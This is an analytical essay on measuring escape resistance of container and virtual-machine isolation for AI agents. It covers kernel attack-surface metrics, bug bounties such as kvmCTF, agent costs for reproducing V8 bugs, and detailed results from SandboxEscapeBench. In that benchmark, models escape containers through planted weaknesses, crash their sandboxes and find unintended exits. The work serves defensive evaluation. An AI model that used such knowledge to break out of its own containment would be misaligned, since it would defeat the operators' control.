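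In the comments, Robert O'Callahan, a developer who has worked extensively with such filters, objected that they can't always do this. For example, a filter can allow or block the call that opens files but can't check which file the program asks for, and opening different files can run very different kernel code. Two containers could therefore get the same score even if one gave a hostile program access to much more of the kernel. Bottomley replied that his tests needed only eight to ten system calls and that counting whole functions already gave an overestimate.

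An LWN reader also complained that the tests showed only what specific workloads reached. In reply, mato (2018) wrote in *Measuring container security* that Nabla allows just eight system calls. This limit is a better argument for Nabla than the traces, because it also applies to hostile code.

The comparison was not neutral either. Nabla Containers' *The choices we make* (2018) says that Nabla is the only one of these products to focus primarily on measuring and minimizing its attack surface to the kernel. Nabla's developers had optimized for the quantity that the test measured. This is a good use of a metric during design, but it makes winning on the same metric less informative.

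### How much of the kernel each layer runs

In *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines*, Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift (2020) recorded which lines of the host kernel ran, instead of whole functions, and subtracted most of the code that also runs on an idle machine. They used four simple tests, which put load on the processor, network, memory and files for ten minutes each.

| | System calls allowed to the host, of about 350 | Host kernel lines run | Share of the kernel |
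|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process | No special limit | 63,163 | 7.8% |
| Firecracker | 36 | 77,392 | 9.6% |
| Linux container | All except 44 | 90,595 | 11.2% |
| gVisor | 53 (68 with host networking) | 91,161 | 11.3% |

Fewer lines of code do not necessarily mean better isolation, because isolation itself requires kernel code. An ordinary process with no isolation has the lowest line count. A container needs extra code to give it a separate network connection and view of the file system, and Firecracker needs the kernel's support for virtual machines. Much of the extra code consists of additional checks within functions that ordinary processes also use. Some of the lines that raise a layer's score therefore help contain the agent.

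The two columns also rank the layers differently. gVisor is close to Firecracker and far ahead of containers when measured by system calls, but it is level with containers by lines of kernel code, which Bottomley had also found. In the processor test, about 89% of the kernel lines that ran under gVisor also ran under the container. gVisor still needs the host for memory, files and network packets, and it uses much of the same kernel code for them.

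A line of code counts the same no matter how often it runs or who controls its input. In the memory test, the container called one of the kernel's memory functions more than a million times and gVisor called it 5,382 times, because gVisor requests memory from the host in large blocks. A program in a container can also set the details of such a request directly, while under gVisor the Sentry sets them. The line count doesn't include this additional obstacle or any flaws in the Sentry's own code.

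Anjali and colleagues were more careful than Bottomley about what their results meant. They wrote that simple tests give only "a hint" about security and that stronger claims would require measuring all the code a platform makes available. They used versions of gVisor and Firecracker from about the beginning of 2020, so the exact figures no longer describe either product.

### Weighting system calls by past exploits

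In *SecQuant*, Jang, Song and colleagues (2022) argue that counting system calls isn't enough because some are much more useful to attackers than others. They collected 298 published exploit programs for the Linux kernel and worked out which calls each one used. Nearly every program has to close files and exit, so counting how many exploits use a call would be misleading. They instead borrowed a technique that search engines use to find the words that distinguish a document.

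A call gets a high weight if it appears in most exploits for the same vulnerability but in few exploits overall. The second part of the weight is

log(298 / (n + 1)) / log(298),

where n is the number of exploits that use the call. If 200 exploits use it, the result is 0.07. If only four do, it is 0.72, about ten times as high. Jang and colleagues multiply this by the share of exploits for the same vulnerability that use the call, adjusted for the vulnerability's severity score, and average the result over the exploits.

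They then made 185 different system calls from inside each container product and recorded what reached the host, including the calls that a product such as gVisor makes on its own in response. Ordinary containers had 4.2 to 7.5 times as much exposure as the products designed for stronger isolation. Some products' scores rose or fell considerably over four and a half years of updates.

Weighting improves on a plain count, but it brings back the problem of discovery effort, because the weights reflect which vulnerabilities people chose to study and which exploits they chose to publish. The paper's summary also describes the isolated products as "4.2 to 7.5 times more secure", but the experiment compared weighted exposure to system calls and did not measure how much longer it took to break out.

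Vendors draw the same inference from cruder counts. Edera's *Sysbox Increases Kernel Attack Surface By 267 Percent* compares Docker with Sysbox, another container product. Edera, which sells a competing isolation product, found that nine of the kernel operations in its test were reachable under Docker and 33 under Sysbox, an increase of 267%. The difference is real, because Sysbox lets containers use kernel features that Docker blocks by default. But the percentage would be the same whether the 24 extra operations were all harmless or one of them gave an attacker direct access to the host.

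### Equal bugs and equal danger

The size of an attack surface indicates the difficulty of escape only if each line of code is equally likely to contain a flaw, and the evidence is against this. In a comment on Bottomley's post, the researcher Yiwen Li wrote that his group had found fewer bugs in the kernel's frequently used code than in its rarely used code. Ordinary workloads mostly run the frequently used code, so Bottomley's tests would have measured the safer part of the kernel, while an attacker would look for flaws in the rarely used code.

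Theisen's crash data seem to suggest the opposite, because code that appeared in crashes had far more known vulnerabilities than code that didn't. The two findings may be compatible, since ten million crashes will include plenty of unusual situations, and a crash is a sign that something went wrong in that code. Either way, the number of flaws per line varies widely, so two layers that expose equal amounts of code could expose very different numbers of flaws.

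A further assumption is that every reachable flaw is equally dangerous. Slides on the horizontal attack profile from the Linux Plumbers Conference list exploitability as missing and the next thing to add. Exploitability makes a large difference. In an invented example, an agent can reach 400 flaws and has a 2% chance of using any given one to escape within its budget, independently of the others. A less capable agent has a 0.02% chance for each. The first agent's overall chance of escape is above 99.9%, while the second's is about 8%.

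| Reachable flaws | Reduction in surface | Chance of escape, capable agent | Chance of escape, less capable agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | None | 99.97% | 7.7% |
| 200 | 50% | 98.2% | 3.9% |
| 40 | 90% | 55.4% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 99% | 7.8% | 0.08% |

Halving the surface halves the risk from the less capable agent but makes almost no difference to the risk from the capable one, which still has 200 flaws to choose from. How much a 50% reduction helps therefore depends on how capable the attacker is, which attack-surface metrics don't measure.

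### What removing an interface achieves

One use of these metrics remains valid despite the objections. If an agent can't reach a piece of code, directly or through something it controls, it can't exploit any flaw in that code. This is true regardless of how many flaws there are, whether anyone has found them, or how skilled the agent is.

gVisor's record of past Linux vulnerabilities contains several examples. Its developers list flaws in the kernel's handling of network packets, of resource limits and of certain system files that would have let code break out of an ordinary container, and say that gVisor blocked them. They also list one that it didn't block. That flaw was in runc, the program that sets up Docker containers, and gVisor's own setup program prepared files in a similar way. Moving system calls out of the host kernel was no help against a mistake in a different component. The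 list comes from gVisor's developers, but each entry makes a specific claim about a known flaw that others can check.

The same reasoning sometimes allows a firm comparison between two layers without weights or bug densities. If everything an agent can reach in layer A is also reachable in layer B, in the same version and with the same freedom to choose inputs, then any way out of A is also a way out of B, so A is at least as strong. Manadhata and colleagues compared channels this way. Cyrus had a counterpart to every channel that Courier opened, plus one more, so Cyrus scored worse whatever the weights. A tailored kernel can be compared with the full kernel it came from in a similar way, provided that tailoring only removes code.

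In most choices between isolation layers, neither option's attack surface contains the other's. In the processor test by Anjali and colleagues, 7,403 lines of the host kernel ran only under Firecracker, 2,725 only under gVisor and 2,079 only under the container. Deciding which is safest therefore requires knowing what is in those lines. Jang and colleagues had the same problem with lists of system calls, and introduced their weights partly to get around it.

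Removing an interface usually means putting something else in its place. gVisor keeps most network processing out of the host kernel by doing it in the Sentry, so the Sentry now contains network code with flaws of its own. Firecracker's designers kept KVM but replaced QEMU because it was large and because, as Agache and colleagues explain, its developers had put flexibility and completeness ahead of security. Leaving out devices removed any flaws in them, which is a good reason to do it. But how hard it is to escape from Firecracker depends on the code its designers wrote and the code they kept, and comparing its size with QEMU's doesn't measure that difficulty. A smaller kernel surface also doesn't stop an agent from leaving through a network service that the operator has allowed it to use.

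## Effort and price: Google's bounty for virtual machine escapes

Code size and vulnerability counts don't account for the attacker. Other measures estimate how much effort or money an attacker needs to break in, which is what escape resistance means. Researchers have tried to measure this by timing attackers at work and by offering them money.

### Effort in place of time

Engineers measure a machine's reliability by how long it tends to run before it fails. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (1993), Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues sought a similar measure for security. Official ratings at the time, such as those in the US Defense Department's Orange Book, graded a system by the safeguards its developers had built in, and a higher grade did not guarantee that the system would resist attacks better.

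Time is a poor yardstick for deliberate attacks, because a system that nobody attacks can run indefinitely without a breach. Littlewood and colleagues replaced it with the effort that attackers spend. This can include money, hours, skill and even practice on a different system. If E is the effort needed for the next breach, which nobody knows in advance, then

R(e) = P(E > e)

is the probability that the system withstands an attack on which somebody spends e. If R is 0.9 at $10,000, an attacker who spends $10,000 has a 10% chance of getting in. The function describes the system's resistance separately from the amount of attacking that goes on. CVE counts and discovery curves mix the two.

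In the simplest version, every extra hour has the same chance of success, however many hours have already failed. This gives

R(e) = exp(−λe),

where λ is the rate of breaches per unit of effort, and the average effort per breach is 1/λ. Littlewood and colleagues saw reasons for doubt. Attackers try their most promising ideas first, so their chances should fall as they go on. They also learn from their failures, which should raise their chances. The two effects might cancel out, but only experiments could show whether they do. It is also possible that R never falls to zero, because some systems might survive any amount of spending.

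The simple version implies that if attackers work independently, only their total effort matters, so 1,000 people who spend an hour each are as dangerous as one person who spends 1,000 hours. Littlewood and colleagues questioned this, and it seems particularly doubtful for a virtual machine, where an attacker may need weeks of study before having any chance of success.

### Timing students

Two of the theory's developers then joined researchers at Chalmers University in Sweden to collect data. *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) describes a pilot experiment on a system of 22 Sun workstations and a shared file server, which other people kept using as normal. The attackers were final-year computer engineering students who, like an agent in a sandbox, started with ordinary access to the system. The researchers planted no weaknesses and accepted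 a substantial risk that nobody would get in. The administrator monitored the system lightly, as usual, while a coordinator enforced the rules and the students reported what they did.

Effort was hard to define. An expert can do more in an hour than a beginner, and the researchers had no agreed way to combine skill with time (smart card evaluators use point scores for this). They avoided the problem by choosing students with similar expertise.

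*A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1997) uses data from intrusion experiments to propose that an attack has three phases. Attackers seldom succeed in the learning phase, and a companion paper, *Security intrusion process* (1997), attributes any early breach to luck. Their chances are considerably higher in the standard attack phase and fall again in the innovative phase, presumably because they have used up the familiar methods and have to invent new ones. Within the standard phase, the times between breaches followed an exponential distribution, as they would if the rate of success were constant.

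Guard, Crossland and colleagues (2004) report in *Developing an empirical study of how qualified subjects might be selected* that this result came from only 24 students in 12 pairs. They considered the sample too small to generalize from, so they planned a larger study. The recorded time included preparation as well as attacks, whether the students worked alone or together. Some students took a very long time to achieve a breach, and others never did. Jonsson and Olovsson had found no reason to reject a constant rate, but acknowledged that they might have too little data to detect a departure from it.

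*Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation* (McQueen, Boyer and colleagues, 2005) interprets the results as an average of about four hours per breach for a pair. If the rate of breaches were constant, a pair would have a 22% chance of a breach in any given hour, and would need 2.8 hours for an even chance and 12 hours for a 95% chance. Four hours is therefore an incomplete answer without the required probability of success.

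The experiment also deliberately left out professional crackers, the attackers who matter most for an isolation layer. Jonsson and Olovsson wanted ordinary users because they thought professionals would only show where their particular system needed repair. An expert looking for an unknown flaw in a virtual machine is probably in something like the innovative phase, to which the exponential result doesn't apply.

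McQueen and colleagues nevertheless used the figure to estimate risk in an industrial control system. They weren't sure whether the four hours were the pair's total or each student's share, and "somewhat arbitrarily" chose eight hours as the average for an attacker who already has a working exploit. In their case study, security improvements had removed 86% of the known vulnerabilities. But the most likely attack route went through a component that had lost only 42% of its known vulnerabilities, and the estimated time to compromise it rose by just 13% to 30%. These estimates came from a model with several unvalidated assumptions, but they illustrate that removing most known vulnerabilities can increase an attacker's effort only slightly.

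### Cost to break

Experiments with volunteers are slow, and few volunteers are experts. Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, suggested using a market to measure security. He defined a system's cost to break as the lowest expected cost for anyone to find and exploit a vulnerability in it.

A company can estimate the minimum cost of breaking into its own product by offering a reward for every new vulnerability and repairing each one until the reports stop. Schechter argued that breaking in must then cost at least as much as the reward, because anyone who could find another vulnerability for less would profit by reporting it. The security company RSA had offered up to $200,000 to anyone who could break its encryption keys, and he thought the prize had set a reassuring lower limit on the cost of breaking them.

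The price of a working exploit sets an upper limit on the cost to break a system. If a tester will sell one for $50,000, a criminal could have bought it for the same price, so the cost to break is at most $50,000. This limit applies only until somebody repairs the flaw.

Schechter also proposed raising the reward gradually so that a company need not overpay. The person who can find a flaw most cheaply can't wait for a much larger reward, because the next-cheapest finder would report the flaw first.

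He gave the example of a system that costs $1,000 to break and so should be strong enough to protect $100 from a thief. He added in a footnote that this assumes the thief can't spread the cost over ten or more thefts. That is a bad assumption for virtual machines, because many hosts run the same software. A $250,000 exploit used on 1,000 hosts costs $250 per host.

### The reward for escaping KVM

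For isolation layers, the closest thing to Schechter's scheme is kvmCTF, which Google announced in *Virtual Escape; Real Reward* (2024). It pays people to attack KVM, the kernel's virtualization code. Participants book time on a virtual machine that runs alone on a physical server, and try to attack the server from inside the virtual machine. They have to use a zero-day in KVM itself. A successful attack gives them a "flag", a piece of data that proves what they achieved.

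A full escape earns $250,000. Lesser rewards include $100,000 for writing anywhere in the host's memory, $50,000 for reading anywhere in it and $20,000 for crashing the host. Dark Reading's *Google opens 250k bug bounty contest for VM hypervisor* notes that the rewards aren't cumulative and that flaws originating in QEMU don't count. kvmCTF therefore sets no price for escaping through QEMU, which is part of the boundary.

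In July 2026, Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026) reported a flaw called Januscape that lets code in a virtual machine take over the host, on both Intel and AMD processors. Hyunwoo Kim, who disclosed it, says he based his kvmCTF entry on it, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *New Linux Flaw Lets Attackers Escape VMs*. In August, The Hacker News (2026) reported that Kim had disclosed another KVM escape, which the kernel's maintainers have fixed. This one works only where the host lets untrusted users run virtual machines inside their virtual machines.

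By Schechter's reasoning, anyone who had seen no top award by June 2026 would have put the cost of an escape above $250,000. After the payment in July, the same reasoning put the cost at $250,000 or less, although the flaw was presumably already in KVM in June. The payment is much better evidence than the absence of an award would have been. It shows that an escape existed and that someone was willing to hand it over for $250,000, but not how much Kim had spent to find it.

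Google also had to choose the size of each reward. In October 2023, when it announced the program, Google planned to pay $34,999 for writing anywhere in memory and $24,999 for reading anywhere, according to Vumetric's *Exploit writers invited to probe Chrome's V8 engine, Google Cloud's KVM* (2023). By the launch eight months later, the first reward had nearly tripled and the second had doubled, but this doesn't mean that KVM had become two or three times as hard to attack. Google had meanwhile dropped a plan to accept exploits for flaws that already had a fix, which may explain part of the increase.

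### Why a reward may go unclaimed

An unclaimed reward is informative only if people have tried to win it. In Littlewood and colleagues' simplest model, the probability of no breach depends on λ multiplied by the total effort. If that effort is zero, the reward will go unclaimed however weak the system is. Google can see who books time on its test machine, but researchers do much of the work of finding a flaw on their own computers.

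People may also decline to try even when escape costs less than the reward. In an invented example, a researcher could spend $20,000 worth of time for a one in ten chance of finding an escape. An escape then costs $200,000 on average, which is below the $250,000 on offer. But bounties usually go to the first person to report a flaw. If the researcher thinks a rival has an even chance of getting there first, the expected payment is

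0.1 × 0.5 × $250,000 = $12,500,

and it makes more sense to work on something else. If others reason the same way, the reward stays unclaimed. Even without rivals, the expected payment would be only $25,000, and many people can't afford to lose $20,000 nine times out of ten for an average profit of $5,000.

Another buyer may pay more than Google for an escape. *What Is a Bug Worth?*, an unsigned website on the economics of vulnerabilities, says that bounty programs mostly buy flaws, brokers buy tested ways to exploit them, and governments buy complete attacks. It also reports that Apple raised its top payment for a complete attack to $2 million in 2025. Schechter argued that if a finder sold a flaw to someone else for less than the reward, the buyer could resell it to the company at a profit. This argument doesn't apply when the buyer pays more than the reward. If a researcher finds a KVM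 escape with $100,000 of work and sells it privately for $1 million, Google's reward goes unclaimed even though the cost to break is still $100,000.

Most of the prices below for different isolation layers come from Pwn2Own, a hacking contest. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Zero Day Initiative, 2026) reports that the May 2026 contest in Berlin paid $1,298,250 for 47 zero-days.

| Target | Buyer | Reward | Outcome |
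|---|---|---|---|
| KVM, full escape | Google | $250,000 | Paid |
| Microsoft Hyper-V, full escape | Pwn2Own | $250,000 | Unclaimed |
| VMware ESX, another virtual machine product | Pwn2Own | $200,000 | Paid |
| Sandbox of Microsoft's Edge browser | Pwn2Own | $175,000 | Paid |
| NVIDIA's software for using its chips in containers | Pwn2Own | $50,000 | Paid |
| Linux kernel, base reward | Google | $21,337 | Standing offer |

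The order fits the common view that virtual machines are stronger than containers, but the buyers set these rewards in advance and may share that view. The kernel reward comes from an older version of Google's rules for kernelCTF, a sister program. If rewards measured strength, $250,000 against $21,337 would make KVM about 12 times as strong as the kernel. The same rules added $10,000 for an exploit that works in 90% of runs, and including that bonus would reduce the ratio to about eight. kernelCTF also accepts exploits for flaws that already have a fix, so the two programs don't buy the same thing.

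The Hyper-V figure comes from an unsigned blog, anintent (2026), which calls it the contest's most revealing number. It would be revealing if several good teams had tried and failed, but the blog doesn't say how many teams worked on Hyper-V and gave up. A team with a Hyper-V escape might have had a better offer or wanted to keep it secret. A contest also lasts three days, and entrants have to make their exploits work on the spot. According to the Zero Day Initiative, one team failed because it couldn't get an attack on OpenAI's Codex running in the time allowed.

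### Bounties beside an agent's costs

All these prices developed in a market where skilled people searched for the bugs. The public results of SEC-bench, a benchmark that tests AI agents on security tasks, allow a rough comparison with the cost of running an AI agent. The results cover 103 known bugs in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. For each bug, they list the bounty, if any, and the cost of a run in which OpenAI's Codex agent, using GPT-5.4, tried to reproduce it.

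The agent reproduced 33 of the bugs. It reproduced one with a $55,000 bounty for $1.87 in 74 calls, and another with the same bounty for $17.99 in 611 calls. Its cheapest success cost $0.94, for a bug with a $5,000 bounty. It failed on a bug with a $62,000 bounty after spending $8.41, and on one with an $8,000 bounty after spending $51.06, the most of any run.

The bounties for the 33 reproduced bugs add up to $486,000, out of $1,540,750 for the whole set. The successful runs cost about $213 in total and the failures about $813. Including the failures, the average is about $31 per reproduced bug. This is a fairer figure than the $6.47 average for successful runs alone, because nobody knows beforehand which runs will work.

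The roughly $1,000 spent on the agent did not buy the same work as the $486,000 in bounties. The original finders had to discover that each bug existed, possibly after searching many places where there was none, while the agent worked only on code known to contain a bug. The agent succeeded if it triggered a crash or made one of the software's internal checks fail, which is far short of controlling the browser, let alone the computer underneath. The bugs had also already been reported, so finding them again would not have earned the agent a bounty.

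The results do show that bounties are a poor guide to how hard a bug is for an agent to reproduce.

| Bounty | Bugs | Reproduced | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None listed | 17 | 10 | 59% |
| $2,000 to $5,000 | 23 | 6 | 26% |
| $5,250 to $15,000 | 26 | 8 | 31% |
| $20,000 to $25,000 | 24 | 3 | 13% |
| $55,000 to $62,000 | 13 | 6 | 46% |

The agent did much better on the bugs with the highest bounties than on those in the row above, whereas the share should fall steadily down the table if higher bounties went with harder bugs. Google seems to pay largely according to the type of bug. The twelve bugs that earned exactly $55,000 are all type confusions, in which a program treats one kind of data as another. Such a bug can be very dangerous and still be easy to trigger. The numbers are small, and each comes from a single agent with one model, so a newer model or a larger budget might produce a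 different pattern.

Cheap reproduction matters most for hosts that haven't installed the latest fixes. Google offers $250,000 for a flaw that has no fix yet. Once the maintainers publish a fix, an attacker knows roughly where the flaw is and can attack machines that still have it. The attacker still has to turn a crash into an escape, but no longer has to pay to find the flaw. Breaking into an unpatched host can therefore cost far less than the bounty for the same flaw.

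Agents can also search for new flaws, as they have in curl and the Linux kernel, which may undermine the lower limit that Schechter drew from unclaimed rewards. A reward has to be high enough to draw specialists away from other paid work, so the amount needed depends on how many people understand KVM and what else they could earn. If more people learned the skill, escapes would become cheaper to buy even if KVM stayed the same. An agent's operator instead pays mainly for tokens and the time needed to check the results.

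A bounty thus puts a price on the labor of one group of attackers at one date. If a new model cut the average cost of finding an escape from $300,000 to $30,000, Google's offer would still be $250,000 the next day. An operator who treated the unclaimed reward as the minimum cost of an escape would then be overestimating that cost more than eightfold, and would probably find out only when someone claimed the reward or used the exploit.

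## Testing agents against known weaknesses: SandboxEscapeBench

A bounty shows what a buyer will pay for an escape. A more direct test is to put an agent in a container, tell it to get out and see whether it does. In March 2026, AISI and researchers at the University of Oxford released SandboxEscapeBench, which does this with 18 tasks. Marchand and colleagues designed it to measure how well a model can break out and have since added results for stronger models.

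### How the test works

Each task gives a model a command line inside a container. The container runs inside a virtual machine, where a file holds the flag, a line of text the model can't normally read without leaving the container. A model that succeeds is still inside the virtual machine, so it does no harm. The instructions describe an escape game for a security company and permit anything necessary to win. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model can escape when asked, not whether it would try unprompted.

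Every task contains a documented weakness that the researchers planted. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* sorts the tasks into three layers. Four concern orchestration software such as Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines. Eight concern the runtime, which starts and runs individual containers, and six concern the host kernel. Across the three layers, eight tasks rely on a configuration mistake, such as giving a container privileges it doesn't need, and the other ten rely on flaws with CVE numbers, dating from 2016 to 2024. AISI keeps a further set of tasks private, partly to protect the integrity of its own evaluations.

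An expert rated each task's difficulty from 1 to 5 for a security professional who knows how container escapes work and can look things up online. A level 1 task should take less than ten minutes, and a level 5 task one to two hours. Two more experts then rated the tasks independently. Their agreement was 0.816 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. That is high, but they agreed more about the easy tasks than the hard ones. All three rated the same three tasks 1, but the third expert gave a 5 to only one of the three tasks the first had rated 5.

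### The March results

Marchand and colleagues first tested nine models, with five runs per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per run. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 succeeded in every run at levels 1 and 2. At level 3, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 40% of runs and GPT-5 in 42%. No model solved a task at level 4 or 5. Smaller models did much worse, and GPT-5-nano succeeded in only 20% of runs at level 1.

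The published overall figures for Opus 4.5 range from 0.49 to 56% because they count different things. The 0.49 matches 44 successes in the 90 planned runs. A later table gives 0.52, apparently because it excludes runs interrupted by errors. The 56% matches the 10 of 18 tasks that the model solved at least once. One of those ten is a level 5 task, which it solved in two of five runs in the updated results. The March results recorded no success at that level.

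Averaged over all the tasks, success rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the token budget:

success rate ≈ *a* + *b* × log₁₀(tokens),

where *a* and *b* differ between models. Going from 100,000 tokens to 1 million thus adds about as much as going from 1 million to 10 million. The researchers did not run separate tests at each budget. They took the full-length runs and checked how many would already have succeeded if someone had stopped them earlier.

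The smooth line is an average over very different tasks. In a hypothetical example, five tasks take a model 30,000, 100,000, 300,000, 1 million and 3 million tokens to solve. The share of tasks it solves rises by 20 percentage points with each roughly threefold increase in budget, which looks gradual, but each task goes from impossible to certain at a single budget. Someone who tested only the 3-million-token task with a budget of 1 million would see only failures and no sign that success was close.

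Some of the real tasks behave like this. In one, the successful runs all used similar numbers of tokens, which suggests that a model must do a minimum amount of work to succeed and that one longer attempt is the best use of money. In another, successful runs ranged from short to very long, so several short attempts might work better. An evaluator who reports only a total budget leaves out how the agent could divide it among attempts.

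The straight line can't go on forever, since no success rate can exceed 100%, but other attack tests had not reached a limit either. Andronchik and Lokhmakov cite research in which performance kept rising with the logarithm of computation for models up to Claude Opus 4.6.

### Finding a weakness and using it

To escape, a model has to find the weakness and then exploit it. Marchand and colleagues separated the two steps by giving Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 a hint that named the type of weakness or the exact CVE. Hints made both models much faster when they had used fewer than about 100,000 tokens, so finding the weakness was probably the main obstacle early in a run.

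With larger budgets, a hint doubled Opus 4.5's success rate on hard tasks and greatly reduced its token use, but hardly improved GPT-5's results. The researchers suggest that GPT-5 may learn useful things about its surroundings while it searches, and that a hint makes it narrow the search too soon. It is also possible that GPT-5 could already find most of the weaknesses with a large budget and was failing to exploit them.

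"Finding" a weakness here means recognizing one that other people have already documented. This is much easier than discovering a zero-day, because the model's training data may describe the weakness, and the model then only has to check whether it is present. Every escape in the March results used a published weakness, but this is weak evidence that the models couldn't find new ones, because a model that finds the planted weakness can complete the task without looking for another.

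### The update at 100 million tokens

The updated results add newer models with a budget of 100 million tokens per run. The table gives the share of runs that succeeded.

| Model | Tokens per run | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 100% | 100% | 41% | 0% | 0% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 100% | 100% | 41% | 0% | 14% | 52% |
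| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 100% | 87% | 66% | 0% | 47% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 100% | 100% | 69% | 0% | 33% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 100 million | 100% | 100% | 71% | 0% | 47% | 68% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 100% | 100% | 86% | 30% | 87% | 84% |

Mythos Preview solved all 18 tasks at least once, while Opus 4.5 solved 10. The larger budget probably doesn't explain all of this gain, because Opus 4.6 had the same budget as Mythos Preview and scored 18 points lower. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found a significant improvement over earlier models on simulated multi-step attacks.

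Mythos Preview failed in 14 of its 90 runs, and the sandbox had crashed in all 14. Marchand and colleagues counted a run as a crash if it ended in a string of failed commands that matched a known type of breakdown. In Mythos Preview's failed runs, the breakdown typically began 16% of the way through, so the model spent most of its turns in an environment that no longer worked. Other models also broke their sandboxes, in 65% of failed runs for Opus 4.6, 63% for GPT-5.4-Pro and 47% for GPT-5.5.

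The score counts a crash as a failure to escape, but a crash should reassure an operator less than other failures do. Of 75 crashes in the runs with the larger budget, 18 made the whole virtual machine unresponsive, typically after the model had used an exploit against the kernel. Crashing a host is easier than controlling it, and Google's kvmCTF pays much less for a crash, but a model that can crash the kernel has already affected something outside its container. If no sandbox had crashed, Mythos Preview's score would have been between 84% and 100%.

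The agent might also get to try again. Andronchik and Lokhmakov point out that a new sandbox starts clean, but the effects of a successful escape on the host persist. Mythos Preview's worst result was one success in five runs. If its true chance of escape on that task is 20% and the runs are independent, it would have an 89% chance of escaping at least once in ten new sandboxes.

The difficulty ratings predicted success less well for the newer models. Three of them never solved a level 4 task but succeeded in a third to a half of runs at level 5, and Mythos Preview did nearly three times as well at level 5 as at level 4. The same three models never solved one kernel task at level 3, although each solved another at level 5 in at least four of five runs. Mistaken ratings don't explain this well, because the second expert rated both level 4 tasks as easier, at level 3. Crashes may be part of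 the reason, since they account for all seven of Mythos Preview's failures at level 4. Either way, the hours a human would need are a poor guide to how hard a task is for an agent, much as Chrome's bounties were.

The benchmark is also close to saturation: the best scores are so near the maximum that it can hardly distinguish between strong models. By March, three models already had perfect scores on the six easiest tasks, at levels 1 and 2, so only the other twelve could separate them. A much more capable model could beat Mythos Preview's score by at most 16 points, and part of that gain could come from better luck with crashes. A model could therefore become far more dangerous to real containers with almost no change in its score. AISI's private tasks may leave more room for improvement, but outsiders can't use them to compare models.

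### What the score measures

The 84% is a fact about Mythos Preview, and it says little about containers in general. Each container in the test had a known way out. Suppose *w* is the probability that an operator's container has a weakness like those in the benchmark, *s* is the agent's chance of escaping if it does, and *u* is its chance of escaping if it doesn't. The overall chance of escape is

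*ws* + (1 − *w*)*u*.

The benchmark estimates *s*. It has no tasks that would give an estimate of *u*, because that would require containers without planted weaknesses.

For a careless operator, *s* may be all that matters. If half of the operator's containers have such a weakness, an increase in *s* from 52% to 84% raises the risk from this source from 26% to 42%. For a careful operator, with a weakness in only 1% of containers, the same increase raises the risk from about 0.5% to 0.8%. If *u* were as high as 2%, it would matter more to that operator than everything the benchmark measures. A product that blocks all 18 tasks shows only that it lacks those 18 weaknesses. The vendor Edera claims no escapes in its *Container Escape Benchmark*, but it ran live tests of only 14 of the 18.

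The average also depends on which weaknesses the designers chose. Sorting the same runs by cause shows this more clearly than sorting them by difficulty.

| Model | Success with configuration mistakes (8 tasks) | Success with documented flaws (10 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 13% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 38% |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 100% | 44% |
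| Claude Mythos Preview | 98% | 74% |

In March, the best models could already exploit nearly every configuration mistake. Almost all the progress since then has been in exploiting documented software flaws. If the benchmark had four tasks with configuration mistakes and 14 with documented flaws, Opus 4.5 would score about 32% and Mythos Preview 79%. With the proportions reversed, they would score about 81% and 92%, and the newer model would look only modestly better.

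For an operator, the separate columns are more useful than the total. Operators should assume that any leading model can escape a container with one of these configuration mistakes. In the second column, an agent that could exploit few old flaws in late 2025 has a successor that can exploit most of them, so delaying fixes has become much riskier. Tight configuration prevents the first kind of escape and quick patching prevents the second. Marchand and colleagues recommend both.

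In their more general advice in March, the researchers considered correctly configured and updated containers appropriate for the models of the time, but also recommended treating plain Docker as insufficient by default. Both can be true if many people run Docker carelessly. But the test included no correctly configured and updated container, so the evidence that such containers are appropriate is mostly that none of the escapes used a new vulnerability. The researchers expected that future systems might find some, and planned further tests for this. Anthropic's Mythos model has since found previously unknown bugs in the Linux kernel, though that doesn't mean it could use them to escape a container.

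Other researchers have tried to test the boundary itself. Rashidi lists SandboxEscapeBench among six benchmarks on escape and related attacks. Another of the six, SandboxEval, checks whether a framework for running safety tests leaks data, allows unauthorized changes to files or permits unwanted network connections when it runs code that a model wrote. Andronchik and Lokhmakov grade sandbox products for escape resistance without using an agent. A product qualifies if it has had no recent CVEs that allow an escape and has continuous automated testing or a tight limit on system calls. It fails if it has had three or more such CVEs and does not filter access to the host kernel. These grades describe the boundary, but they depend on how hard people have looked for flaws. Testing with planted weaknesses avoids that dependence.

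### Exits that the designers missed

While developing the benchmark, Marchand and colleagues found that models had escaped by four unintended routes. Two used default login settings in the tool that created the virtual machine. In the other two, the model exploited a different kernel flaw from the planted one, which was possible because an old kernel contains many. Opus 4.5 did this even though its task supplied a ready-made program for exploiting the planted flaw. The researchers closed all four routes.

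SandboxEscapeBench's designers built the environment themselves, knew what it contained and intended it to have exactly one escape route. An ordinary operator has a larger system, less time to inspect it and probably more overlooked escape routes. AISI similarly concludes that gaps easily get into container setups, even when the people designing them are thinking about security.

The benchmark needed the fixes, because a task meant to test one flaw is misleading if models solve it by exploiting another. But the unintended routes were perhaps the most realistic part of the test, since an attacker will use any route that works. They are also the only cases in which the models found weaknesses the designers had not planted, even if those weaknesses were well known elsewhere.

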